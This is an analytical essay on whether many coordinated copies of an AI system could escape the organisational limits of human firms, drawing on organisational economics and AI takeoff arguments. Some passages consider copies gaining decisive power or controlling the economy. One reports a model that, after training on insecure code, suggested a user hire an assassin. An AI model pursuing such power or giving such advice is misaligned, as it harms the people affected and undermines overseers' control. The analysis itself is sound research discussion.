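# Whether superhuman organising ability would free an AI system from the limits of human-scale reasoning

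## The claim, the reply and three meanings of escape

Organising ability is skill at dividing a problem, assigning the parts, passing information between workers and combining the results. People depend on it because one person has limited memory, attention and time, and organisations run into their own limits as they grow. A common claim is that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) system would avoid those limits, since it could run many copies of itself that share memory, goals and half-finished work. The usual reply is that limits on computing, communicating and knowing apply to any system. The disagreement matters most for AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, because some arguments for a fast takeoff depend on very large numbers of copies working together well.

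### A proof too large for one person

Mathematicians met the human version of the problem when they classified the finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of an object, and finite simple groups are to other finite groups roughly what prime numbers are to whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them. According to a count reproduced in EMS Magazine (2026), the proof took up between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, almost all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. The mathematicians had no global strategy until the 1970s, and no one could state the full theorem while the work went on, because new simple groups kept turning up.

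Daniel Gorenstein, who oversaw the programme, dated its completion to February 1981. Elwes (2006) reports in *An enormous theorem* that many mathematicians stayed sceptical, and they had some reason to. *The Classification*, an account on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, describes an 800-page manuscript on one family of groups, the "quasi-thin" case, which never appeared in print and had holes in its arguments. The proof was therefore incomplete until mathematicians later closed that gap. Scientific American reported in 2015 that four specialists had written a 350-page overview to guide readers through the proof. Work of that kind is a coordination cost, meaning time, computing and errors that go into working together instead of into the task.

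A single handover can ruin a project. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's statement *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, one team used English units and another metric for a key operation of the spacecraft. Several anomalies during the flight suggested trouble with the software. NASA (2009) attributes the failure to act on them to an incomplete understanding of the craft's design and poor communication within the operations team.

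### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how organisations decide, named the underlying condition bounded rationality. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), contrasts it with the classical model of choice, in which the decision-maker knows every option, can work out what follows from each, is certain how much each outcome is worth, and can place all outcomes on one scale. Real decision-makers have to search for options, know the consequences only roughly, and often have no single scale.

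So they search, and they stop at the first option that meets their standard for good enough. Simon called this satisficing. The standard rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. One could object that a rational searcher would continue until the effort of looking further outweighed the benefit. Simon answered that weighing the two is itself a calculation, in a situation that was already too complex to calculate.

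People can also make an impossible decision manageable by replacing a vague goal with a concrete one that lets them measure their progress. Or they can divide the decision among specialists linked by lines of communication and authority. Simon calls large organisations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

The machinery has drawbacks, and Simon observed one in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for control, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between physical upkeep and the supervision of play. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't, because nobody had a measurable relation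 between spending and results, and the two managers' rough ideas of that relation were incompatible. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult help.

Simon used the term "subgoal identification" to describe how people judge a decision by the part of the goal they are responsible for. He and a colleague, Dearborn, later found this pattern among executives who had all read the same company case. Those from sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, and those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

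Milwaukee had two separate problems. The managers had conflicting ideas of what a playground was because of their own training and positions. Nobody knew how spending related to results either, which would have been a problem for whoever held the budget.

### What the phrase "organising ability" covers

At least three abilities go by this name, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

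Ordering one's own reasoning means choosing what to look into, in what sequence, and when to stop. It is close to what Simon called procedural rationality, which *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* defines as behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation. An AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps with the help of tools, needs this ability even when it works alone. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, likens that window to the cognitive limits of people and concludes that AI agents need organisational structure for much the same reason. This is an analogy and he offers no measurement for it. (The AI system under study also drafted the paper, under Waites's direction.)

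Coordinating many copies is a different skill. A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but they may hold different information. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate coordination from competence, which is how well each member of a firm does its own tasks. In their economic model, more competent members raise output at every firm size, while better coordination changes how output per member varies as the firm grows.

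The third kind of work is directing people and institutions. People are not copies of the AI system, and they have aims of their own. Simon observed that employees accept an employer's authority only within some zone. An AI system that coordinated its own copies without friction would still depend on human speech, attention and consent to direct people. The claim about escape relies on copying, so it bears on coordination among copies and gives much less support to predictions about running a government or a company full of people.

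In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual names for what might result. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence, the form the claim concerns, consists of many smaller intellects and improves by gaining members or organising its existing members better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

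The same notes point out weaknesses in that form. It needs tasks that split into parallel parts, and it generally has more communication overhead than one fast mind. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others and so has the same "indirect reach". A collective of copies might therefore overcome these weaknesses by inventing a faster or better thinker, if it can do the research.

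In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explicitly compare artificial superintelligence with organisations. Their rough bar is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system may itself be a collective of millions of instances. They also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Ten more years of that growth would allow some ten billion instances for each one that can run today, unless newer models need far more computing apiece. On those numbers, getting the copies to work together usefully would be harder than running enough of them.

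### The argument and the reply

The claim becomes easier to test as an argument with four premises:

1. The limits on human organisations come from features of human minds.
2. Copies of an AI system lack those features.
3. No other limit binds near human scale.
4. The resulting advantage is large enough, and arrives quickly enough, to drive a fast takeoff or to give one system decisive power.

The first two draw on Imas and colleagues, who trace the falling returns of large human organisations to finite attention and memory, private aims, and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words, so that each handover loses some of it). Two people who build a software product side by side can hold the whole design in mind and fix mismatches immediately. If the work is spread over twenty people in subteams, they spend more time in meetings, lose meaning in handovers and drift towards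 their subteams' goals. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one model need not have these problems, because they have identical weights, can hand over their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. Whether AI coordination will improve that far is, they say, an open empirical question.

Premise 1 is too strong. Although the Milwaukee managers' conflicting pictures fit it well, the lack of a relation between money and results does not fit it at all.

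The third premise is easy to leave unstated. Imas and colleagues move straight from the shared weights and state of copies to describing thousands of instances that explore separate branches of a problem and share verified results in real time. Whether thousands of instances would achieve much more than fifty depends on the problem as well as on the copies. If some other limit took hold at fifty workers, removing the human limits would change little.

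*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, supports premise 4 with a historical argument. It argues that human groups such as the Spanish conquistadors have repeatedly used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, so strong superiority on even one or two dimensions may be enough. This supports the idea that small advantages can matter a great deal, but it does not show that better organisation among copies would supply such an advantage, or how fast. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded about speed. They say that AI that improves AI research could in principle produce growth whose rate keeps rising, but that in finite systems frictions typically slow such growth long before it runs away, and nobody knows where they would set in for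 AI.

The reply is that premise 3 is false. Some bounds come from physics, logic or the structure of the task rather than from human minds, so they apply to a team of AI copies as well as to a team of people. Simon had already described the computational powers of "men and computers" as limited.

A critic can accept everything in premise 2 and still make this reply. Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying of program and memory, high-bandwidth sharing of experience, and direct pooling of what copies learn, yet they hold in the same chapter that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. If two copies of one model were in charge of the Milwaukee playgrounds, they would have the same picture of a playground and no careers to protect, and they could read each other's notes in full. The quarrel would probably stop. But they would still need to run trials over several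 summers to learn how much good a dollar of upkeep does compared with a dollar of supervision.

In its usual form, though, the reply is incomplete. Every system has bounds, but that doesn't mean the bounds are near human scale, and premise 3 is only about limits near human scale. Genewein and colleagues accept the bounds and still think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, especially if one counts collectives. To defeat premise 3, a critic has to argue about where the limits lie.

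### Weak, middle and strong escape

"Escape" can mean three things here.

In the weak sense, the limit still exists but is higher than it is for people. In a modest example from Simon's lecture, a company with fluctuating demand must decide how much to produce and how much stock to hold. Solving this problem exactly often takes an intolerable amount of calculation. Simon and his co-workers assumed that all the costs follow quadratic curves, which makes the best rule easy to compute. That rule is optimal for the simplified company but only good enough for the real one. Simon reported some agreement that formal procedures for reordering stock had cut American firms' inventories significantly. Calculation had raised the limit on what firms could work out, but they were still satisficing.

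In the middle sense, escape means that each added member raises output per member, however large the workforce gets. Imas and colleagues call such a workforce "supercooperative". In a supercooperative software team, the two-hundredth engineer would make the other 199 more productive, and each later engineer would do the same for the rest of the team. The team's total output would still be finite, because computers, energy and demand for the work would be finite.

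Escape in the strong sense means that nothing limits what the system can compute, know or coordinate. The closest thing to an example is a machine running what Genewein and colleagues call universal AI, a mathematical agent that by definition achieves the best possible average score across all computable tasks. No computer can run this agent, and real systems can only approximate it. Even this agent could learn only so much from a given amount of data, because the theory that describes it also sets the maximum data efficiency for any intelligent system.

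The two sides can end up arguing about different claims when they don't specify which sense of escape they mean. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes machines approaching the limits of physical possibility, which already concedes that there are limits. A critic who replies that no system can escape the laws of physics or computation has refuted the strong sense, which neither that page nor Genewein and colleagues defend. Lossless handover between copies is a good reason to expect a weak escape, but treating it as a reason to expect endless growth is the opposite mistake.

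Both sides could cite the same finding. In one worked example from Imas and colleagues, a firm of human coders does best at six members. If experiments found that copies of an AI model did best at six hundred, a defender would call that an escape from human limits, and a critic would point out that a best size still exists. Both would be right, and the figure alone would not settle premise 4. A weak escape could be enough for a fast takeoff if the new limit were far enough above the old one, while a middle escape might not be, because output per member can keep rising forever in steps too small to matter.

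## Why human organisations stop gaining from size

Premise 1 of the argument for escape attributes the limits of human organisations to human minds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) makes almost the same claim, that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Economists have proposed such obstacles since the 1930s, and several have little to do with minds.

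### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. He first had to explain why firms exist at all. Prices can direct production without managers, because workers move to trades that pay better, whereas inside a firm they change departments when ordered to. Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each deal, and a long-term contract has to cover needs that nobody can foresee. Employment avoids much of this, since workers agree in advance to follow orders within certain limits.

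Organising can save these costs, and the economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, had argued that the hope of monopoly profit gives firms another reason to expand. Coase offered three reasons why firms still stop growing before they replace the whole market. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last. An entrepreneur who directs more transactions may make more mistakes about where people and materials are worth most. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more, including organising ability. Coase reports the argument that able people would rather head a small business of their own than a department of a large one.

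A firm grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as leaving it to the market or another firm. Coase expected a firm's organising costs and mistakes to rise as its transactions became more spread out and more varied, and as price changes became more likely.

Firm size is a poor gauge of how well people coordinate, because it depends on how the cost of organising work inside a firm compares with the cost of using markets. Coase thought the telephone would tend to enlarge firms by making distant operations cheaper to run. He added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using markets by more. People would be coordinating better in both cases.

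Real firms do not seem to have a fixed size limit either. Canback argues in *Limits of Firm Size* that if size had no disadvantages, each industry would end up with a single firm. If each industry had one best size, a growing economy would split into more and more firms of that size. Neither is happening, and he cites the economist Robert Lucas's observation that existing firms meet most changes in demand by growing or shrinking. Human memory and attention presumably did not change with demand, so something else must help determine how large a firm can usefully be.

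### Orders that lose their meaning

The best-known account of rising management costs is Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes it at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. The shortfall, called control loss, compounds down the hierarchy.

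If 90% of what a superior intends survives each level, 81% is left after two levels and about 53% after six. If every manager has ten subordinates, six levels are enough to direct a million workers. Their total output would still be far larger than a small firm's, but each worker would deliver only about half of what the head of the firm intended while earning a full wage. In Williamson's model, the firm should stop adding levels when the extra output no longer pays for the extra wages.

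Flatter hierarchies have fewer levels but busier managers. One person can direct a hundred workers through ten managers, so orders pass down two levels. If each person directs only five others, orders must pass down three levels, and with 90% surviving each level, the share that reaches the workers falls from 81% to 73%. But managers with fewer subordinates can give each of them more time. If that raised the share surviving each level above about 93%, the taller hierarchy would do better.

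Williamson gave two explanations for control loss. One is that information is garbled as it passes from person to person, which he illustrated with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments. In one experiment, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the final drawing was a recognisable cat. The other explanation is limited capacity. When a firm grows, a top executive who was already fully occupied can keep up with the new parts only by knowing less about each part. Williamson held that control loss would occur even if subordinates shared their superiors' objectives perfectly.

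Error-free copying would prevent the garbling, but the executive would still be short of capacity. Any decision-maker that can absorb only a limited amount of information has to trade breadth against detail, a constraint that the economist Roy Radner later modelled for processors in general. Human limits determine how soon an executive runs out of capacity as the organisation grows, but any finite decision-maker would eventually run out.

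Economists also disagree about whether control loss stops firms from growing, a dispute Goubko and Mishin review in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*. Martin Beckmann calculated in 1960 that administrative costs rise roughly in proportion to a firm's size, and concluded that they could not limit the firm's growth. Calvo and Wellisz found in 1978 that a firm's ability to grow depends on how its managers monitor staff. In Qian's 1994 model, profit keeps rising with size, but by less and less.

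In Goubko and Mishin's model, firm size may or may not have a limit, depending on how steeply the cost of a manager, and so the manager's pay, rises with the size of the unit. If it rises less than proportionally, there may be no limit. They cite estimates that doubling a unit's size would raise its manager's pay by only about 15 to 32%, which would mean that real firms have no built-in limit. But they call for better measurement, and their model leaves out much of what worried Williamson because it assumes that managers observe effort perfectly and report it without distortion.

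People can also check what they have heard. Williamson's multiplication assumes that nobody systematically corrects errors, but a subordinate who repeats an order back lets the superior correct them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject a rival model by Marris and Mueller, in which monitoring can offset errors, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their argument holds for a single pass down the chain, but the superior still has the original and can send it again.

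van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable. In their simulation a manager with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks slightly wrong questions. An honest subordinate answers them, and the answers make her picture worse. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, and the other two collapsed when the runs were longer. However, no collapse appeared in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the questions. It appeared once they made the relationship steeper, citing experiments on how people distort messages that make little sense to them. The simulation therefore says more about human memory than about organisations in general.

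Even if control loss is real, it does not obviously explain why firms stop gaining from size. Ten firms could merge and carry on as before, with head office stepping in only where a joint decision helps. The merged firm should then do at least as well as the ten separate ones, because few orders would have to pass through many layers of management. Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asks why a large firm can't do everything a collection of small firms can do and more, and writes that nobody has devised an adequate answer.

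### Too many people to talk to

Unlike Williamson, who studied hierarchies, Frederick Brooks focused on coordination between people working on the same project. Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who have to train them, and they increase the number of people who may need to talk to each other.

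A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a group ten times larger has 110 times as many pairs. If every pair had to coordinate, people in a growing organisation would soon spend the whole working day talking.

Most organisations avoid this by keeping only a few of the links. In a strict hierarchy everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, so a hundred people need only 99 links, which eases Brooks's problem. But people in different branches can reach each other only through their managers, and each handover can garble the message, which adds to Williamson's problem.

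Modular design reduces how much people have to discuss. Designers divide a product into parts and agree early on how the parts will connect, so a team can change the inside of its own part without consulting anyone. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. If they are split into ten teams of ten, there are 450 pairs within the teams and 45 among the team leaders, for a total of 495, a tenth as many. This works only if the parts affect one another just at a few agreed points and everyone respects the agreement. The mismatch between English and metric units in the Mars Climate Orbiter mission broke such an agreement.

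Groups without bosses also need coordination. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a law partnership whose members take no orders from one another but have to know who is expert in what and who has time to help. As the partnership grows, finding the right person to ask becomes difficult, so someone has to collect that information and pass it on. This person can serve far more colleagues than a supervisor could, because the job involves no decisions.

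Brooks's formula counts the pairs of people in a group who might need to coordinate. The task determines how many of them actually do, and the time and effort each pair spends depends on the people. A hundred workers who talked a thousand times faster would still form 4,950 possible pairs, and many of those pairs would still have to coordinate if the task were badly divided.

### Saving the experts' time

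Hierarchies can also help people to share knowledge. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a model in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement is useful when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. It spares workers years of learning answers they would seldom use and keeps routine questions away from specialists.

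For example, an expert who can deal with 40 hard problems a day can support an organisation that handles 1,000 problems a day if its workers pass on 4% of them. If more training cuts that share to 1%, the same expert can support an organisation that handles 4,000 problems a day. But all the workers have to learn more, and at some point it becomes cheaper to hire another expert or add a layer of intermediate specialists.

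Some evidence suggests that the benefit is large. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* fits a model of this type to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, and estimates that working hierarchically raises productivity by at least 30%. The figure depends on the model because it doesn't come from a randomised experiment. In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) report that the young empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though they helped to develop the theory themselves.

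Garicano's hierarchy is a way to ration expertise, which stays scarce because people learn slowly and one at a time. If an organisation could give every worker the expert's knowledge for free, it would have no reason to send hard problems upward. It might still do so, though, if the best solver were expensive to run.

### Know-how that people cannot put into words

Some knowledge is hard to pass on however much time the expert has. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out one face from thousands without being able to say how. Much skilled work is similar. An experienced engineer may sense that a design will fail before finding the reason, and a successor does not gain that ability from the engineer's notes alone.

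Hadfield and Koh quote Polanyi's phrase to support the point that human communication is slow, but slowness is a different problem from being unable to say something. Faster speech would help an engineer with too much to explain, but one who has no words for what she knows would have to let her successor work beside her for some months. Organisations do this through apprenticeship, which takes up the expert time that Garicano's hierarchy is meant to save.

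The difficulty of sharing tacit knowledge is a limit of human minds, because people can pass on a skill only by describing it or showing it. Friedrich Hayek's work on prices concerns a different kind of limit, in which people lack knowledge because the facts are elsewhere. A perfect copy of an engineer would have her judgement but would still not know what had happened at the factory that morning.

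### Effort that nobody can tell apart

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone tries to do a good job. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) drops that assumption. In his model, as Border (2004) sets it out in *Moral hazard in teams*, team members choose how much effort to make, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort. They see only the total output, which rises with each member's effort.

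Suppose ten partners share their output equally, and each can make an effort that costs him 30 and adds 100 to the total. If they all do so, they produce 1,000, and each receives 100, or 70 after subtracting the cost of his effort. If one partner slacks off, the total falls to 900, but he keeps his full share of 90 and is 20 better off. The same reasoning applies to the other nine. The problem worsens with size, since a partner in a group of a hundred would receive only 1 of the 100 he adds.

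The partners cannot solve this simply by threatening to punish a shortfall. They don't know who caused it, and if they have to divide all the output among themselves, whatever some lose goes to the others. Holmstrom proposed a principal outside the team who could pay each member 100 if output reaches 1,000 and nothing otherwise, keeping the 900 when they fall short. A member who slacked would then lose 100 to save 30. Holmstrom concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

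The remedy has weaknesses. The principal in this example would profit from a failure, and so would have a reason to cause one. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the scheme does not generally work when members dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and reported that data from a large American population survey fit this. One slacker in a team of five is fairly easy to detect from the results, but in a team of five hundred, ordinary luck would hide his effect on them.

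Holmstrom's problem arises when team members want different things and their work is combined in such a way that the output doesn't show who did what. If they all shared one goal, nobody would slack, but a manager would still struggle to tell from the output which part of the team to improve. The Milwaukee managers had this difficulty with their playgrounds, even though nobody there was shirking.

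### Which causes belong to human minds

Premise 1 is right about some of these causes. Garbled messages, slow learning and tacit know-how come from how human minds store and pass on information. They could disappear if something other than people did the work, but the structure of the task would stay the same.

It is less clear whether an AI system would avoid conflicting interests. Replacing people with AI agents removes these conflicts only if the agents want the same thing. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build agents with no wish to shirk. They also point out that a designer cannot fully specify a reward, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what such an agent is pursuing.

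How much each cause contributes is unsettled. Coase found it hard to say whether rising management costs or higher input prices mattered more. The table below sorts the causes by origin and marks the disputed points.

| Cause | Where it comes from | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages garbled between levels (Williamson) | Human minds | Whether it limits size at all: Beckmann and Qian conclude that hierarchy costs do not, and checking can correct errors |
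| Too much for the top to take in (Williamson) | Structure of the task, for any finite decision-maker; human minds determine how soon | How much a firm can avoid by leaving its divisions alone |
| Growing number of possible links (Brooks) | Structure of the task | How far hierarchy and modular design remove it |
| Slow learning and scarce experts (Garicano) | Human minds | Whether scarcity would return if the best solver were costly to run |
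| Know-how that people cannot state (Polanyi) | Human minds | Little, once separated from facts that are simply elsewhere |
| Slacking when rewards are shared (Holmstrom) | Conflicting interests | Whether designers can give AI agents a truly common goal |
| Contributions that output does not reveal (Holmstrom) | Structure of the task | Little |
| Managers who prefer their own small business (Coase) | Conflicting interests | How much it matters beside management costs |
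| Work that is scattered, varied and changing (Coase) | Structure of the task | Whether new tools help firms more than they help markets |

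## What copies of an AI can share and people cannot

Premise 2 of the argument for escape is that copies of an AI system lack the features that limit human organisations. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence and expect all six to grow with computing power. Each would ease some difficulty that people have in coordinating, but none gives the copies a common goal.

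### Six advantages and the human limits they would ease

People talk and read slowly, so Brooks's pairs of colleagues need long meetings, and Williamson's executives can absorb only part of what their subordinates know. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Faster communication would shorten each exchange but not reduce the number needed. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little of what they think. Machines with fast connections may never need to form them, which could be a drawback. Models trained on human writing do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

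Higher processing speed would make experts less scarce. In Garicano's hierarchy, an expert who thinks ten times faster can support a larger organisation. More computing power can either speed up each line of reasoning or run more lines in parallel, but only faster reasoning helps when each step depends on the one before.

A larger working memory would remove the need for some coordination. If one worker could hold in mind the whole design of a software product that now takes twenty people, most of the handovers between those people would be unnecessary. Williamson's executive could also know more about each part of the firm.

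The ability to move between machines matters least here. It would let a firm keep an AI worker's know-how when a computer wore out, whereas a firm loses an engineer's know-how when the engineer retires. The AI worker could also run close to the data it needs, but it would still have to read that data.

Exact copies can share the most, because operators can copy a system's memory as well as its program. A copy of an AI engineer would have the original's tacit know-how from the start. Copying would also relieve the shortage of experts, as long as the copies were cheap to run. A copy that began with a colleague's entire memory would need no briefing, which would avoid the errors a briefing can introduce.

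The last advantage is that copies can share what they learn from their different experiences after they separate. They can store and replay each other's records. Copies with the same weights can also average the weight changes that each one's experience would produce, so that every copy learns from all of them. Averaging works less well for specialists whose weights have diverged. Records can also mislead. If a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong, someone who reads the files may credit the drug with their recovery. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make one's own.

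### Merged goals and loyal copies

None of this would stop Holmstrom's partners from slacking. The cryptographer Wei Dai has proposed two ways AI systems might avoid such conflicts of interest.

AIs that want to cooperate could merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with companies. Companies can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could create a third AI to act for both. For example, if one AI valued forests and another valued farmland, their successor could give each goal an agreed weight and choose how to use land by the combined score.

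The two AIs would still have to bargain over the weights once. They would also need goals that someone can identify and combine, and current language models may not have such goals. Hadfield and Koh cite work that challenges the idea that these models have stable preferences.

Dai's other proposal, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), does not require a merger. If all of a company's workers were copies of an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants, they would have no reason to shirk or hide information, so nobody would have to monitor them. Dai thought this would eliminate almost all internal coordination costs and let companies grow much larger. He saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not control the whole economy, which raises the old question of central planning.

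Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that loyal copies would still know different things and that spreading information among them could take a lot of effort. When he worked in large companies, he found that any plan the company had was too large and complex to understand easily, but not that his aims conflicted with the company's. Explaining the full plan to everyone might take too much effort even if everyone were loyal.

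Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Loyal divisions could run like separate companies, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases when coordinating them would help. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer face the test of competition, though he guessed that this effect was small. He came to agree that conflicts of interest were significantly larger than the other problems. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also said that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly.

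This is close to Williamson's puzzle of why ten firms cannot merge and carry on as before. If a company's divisions can leave each other alone, the problems Shah described need not stop it from growing. But a hundred divisions that mostly work separately will produce about a hundred times as much as one. That removes a cap on the company's size without making each worker more productive, so it is not escape in the middle sense.

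### The fully automated firm

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel combines copying, merging and loyalty in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. In Patel's version, copies of an AI Pichai replace 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and review every change to the code. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. Instead of text, the copies exchange the internal numbers that a model computes with, which Patel expects to prevent nearly all misunderstandings. The firm can also duplicate a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

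Patel thinks a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, so he doesn't conclude that one firm must take over the economy. He also expects a worse conflict of interest at the top, since shareholders would know as little as they do today while the AI managers knew everything. In a footnote, he considers whether copies should communicate in discrete symbols after all, because compressing information might force them to find what matters in it, a point Lawrence makes about people.

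One reader objected in the comments that communication between agents uses computing power. Suppose a firm has $1,000 to spend on computing for a project. One agent can use all of it for the work. Two agents might finish in about half the time, but if their messages cost $100, only $900 is left for the work. The reader guessed that AI workers would usually be fast enough for cost to matter more than time, so firms would often prefer a single agent. The objection is weaker when time matters a great deal, as in a race between AI developers, or when a task is too big for one agent.

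Hadfield and Koh predict larger firms for a different reason. If each extra unit costs a firm less to produce than the last, the largest firm can undersell its rivals. AI agents could lower costs in this way because their work generates training data, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. Human workers also learn on the job, but more data stops helping them much sooner. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine or split up their capabilities. As AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm and markets begin to value similar capabilities, the model's economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries.

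But AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to search for products and check prices on their own, and suggest that agents able to read each other's source code could make commitments that people cannot. Firms would have less reason to merge if their agents could cooperate this easily. As with Coase's telephone, the effect on firm size depends on whether the cost of using markets falls more than the cost of organising work within a firm.

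### Same weights, different ends

Two copies that share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it if they have read different files. Honest copies could settle this by exchanging evidence, though that takes some communication. Disagreements are harder to settle when their users give them different goals.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which cooperation is best for the group but each player gains by defecting. The modern models always defected when they played a game once and had no way to make agreements. Contracts and a trusted mediator restored the most cooperation. AI agents with separate goals may therefore need some of the same institutions that people use, despite the time and effort these take.

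Copies might cooperate without contracts if each reasoned that the other would make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. At a stated similarity of 100%, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. Some models therefore fail to cooperate even when told they are facing a copy. This does not show that copies would betray each other on a joint task, because the game deliberately sets the players' interests against each other and the experiment took only ten samples for each decision.

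Exact copies may also be rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Two instances working on different parts of a project already have different prompts.

Small differences between players matter more in large groups. In a model by Kundu and colleagues, each player assumes that any other player would copy its change of strategy with probability *b*. With *n* players, a stable outcome can fall short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range between a player's best and worst payoffs. If *b* is 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 1% of that range for two players and 63% for a hundred. The actual shortfall may be much smaller.

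Specialised training could also change the copies' goals. Dai expects that copies could specialise and would probably remain loyal. But Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Training for ordinary jobs may well be harmless, but a firm would have to check whether it had changed the copies' goals.

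### Shared blind spots

Thinking alike can weaken a group even when all its members are loyal. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conditions nearly assume the conclusion, because they guarantee that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another can improve on it. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether real groups need diversity, so researchers have to measure how similar AI models' errors are.

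The errors that language models make are often very similar, even across different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company or with the same architecture tend to make similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

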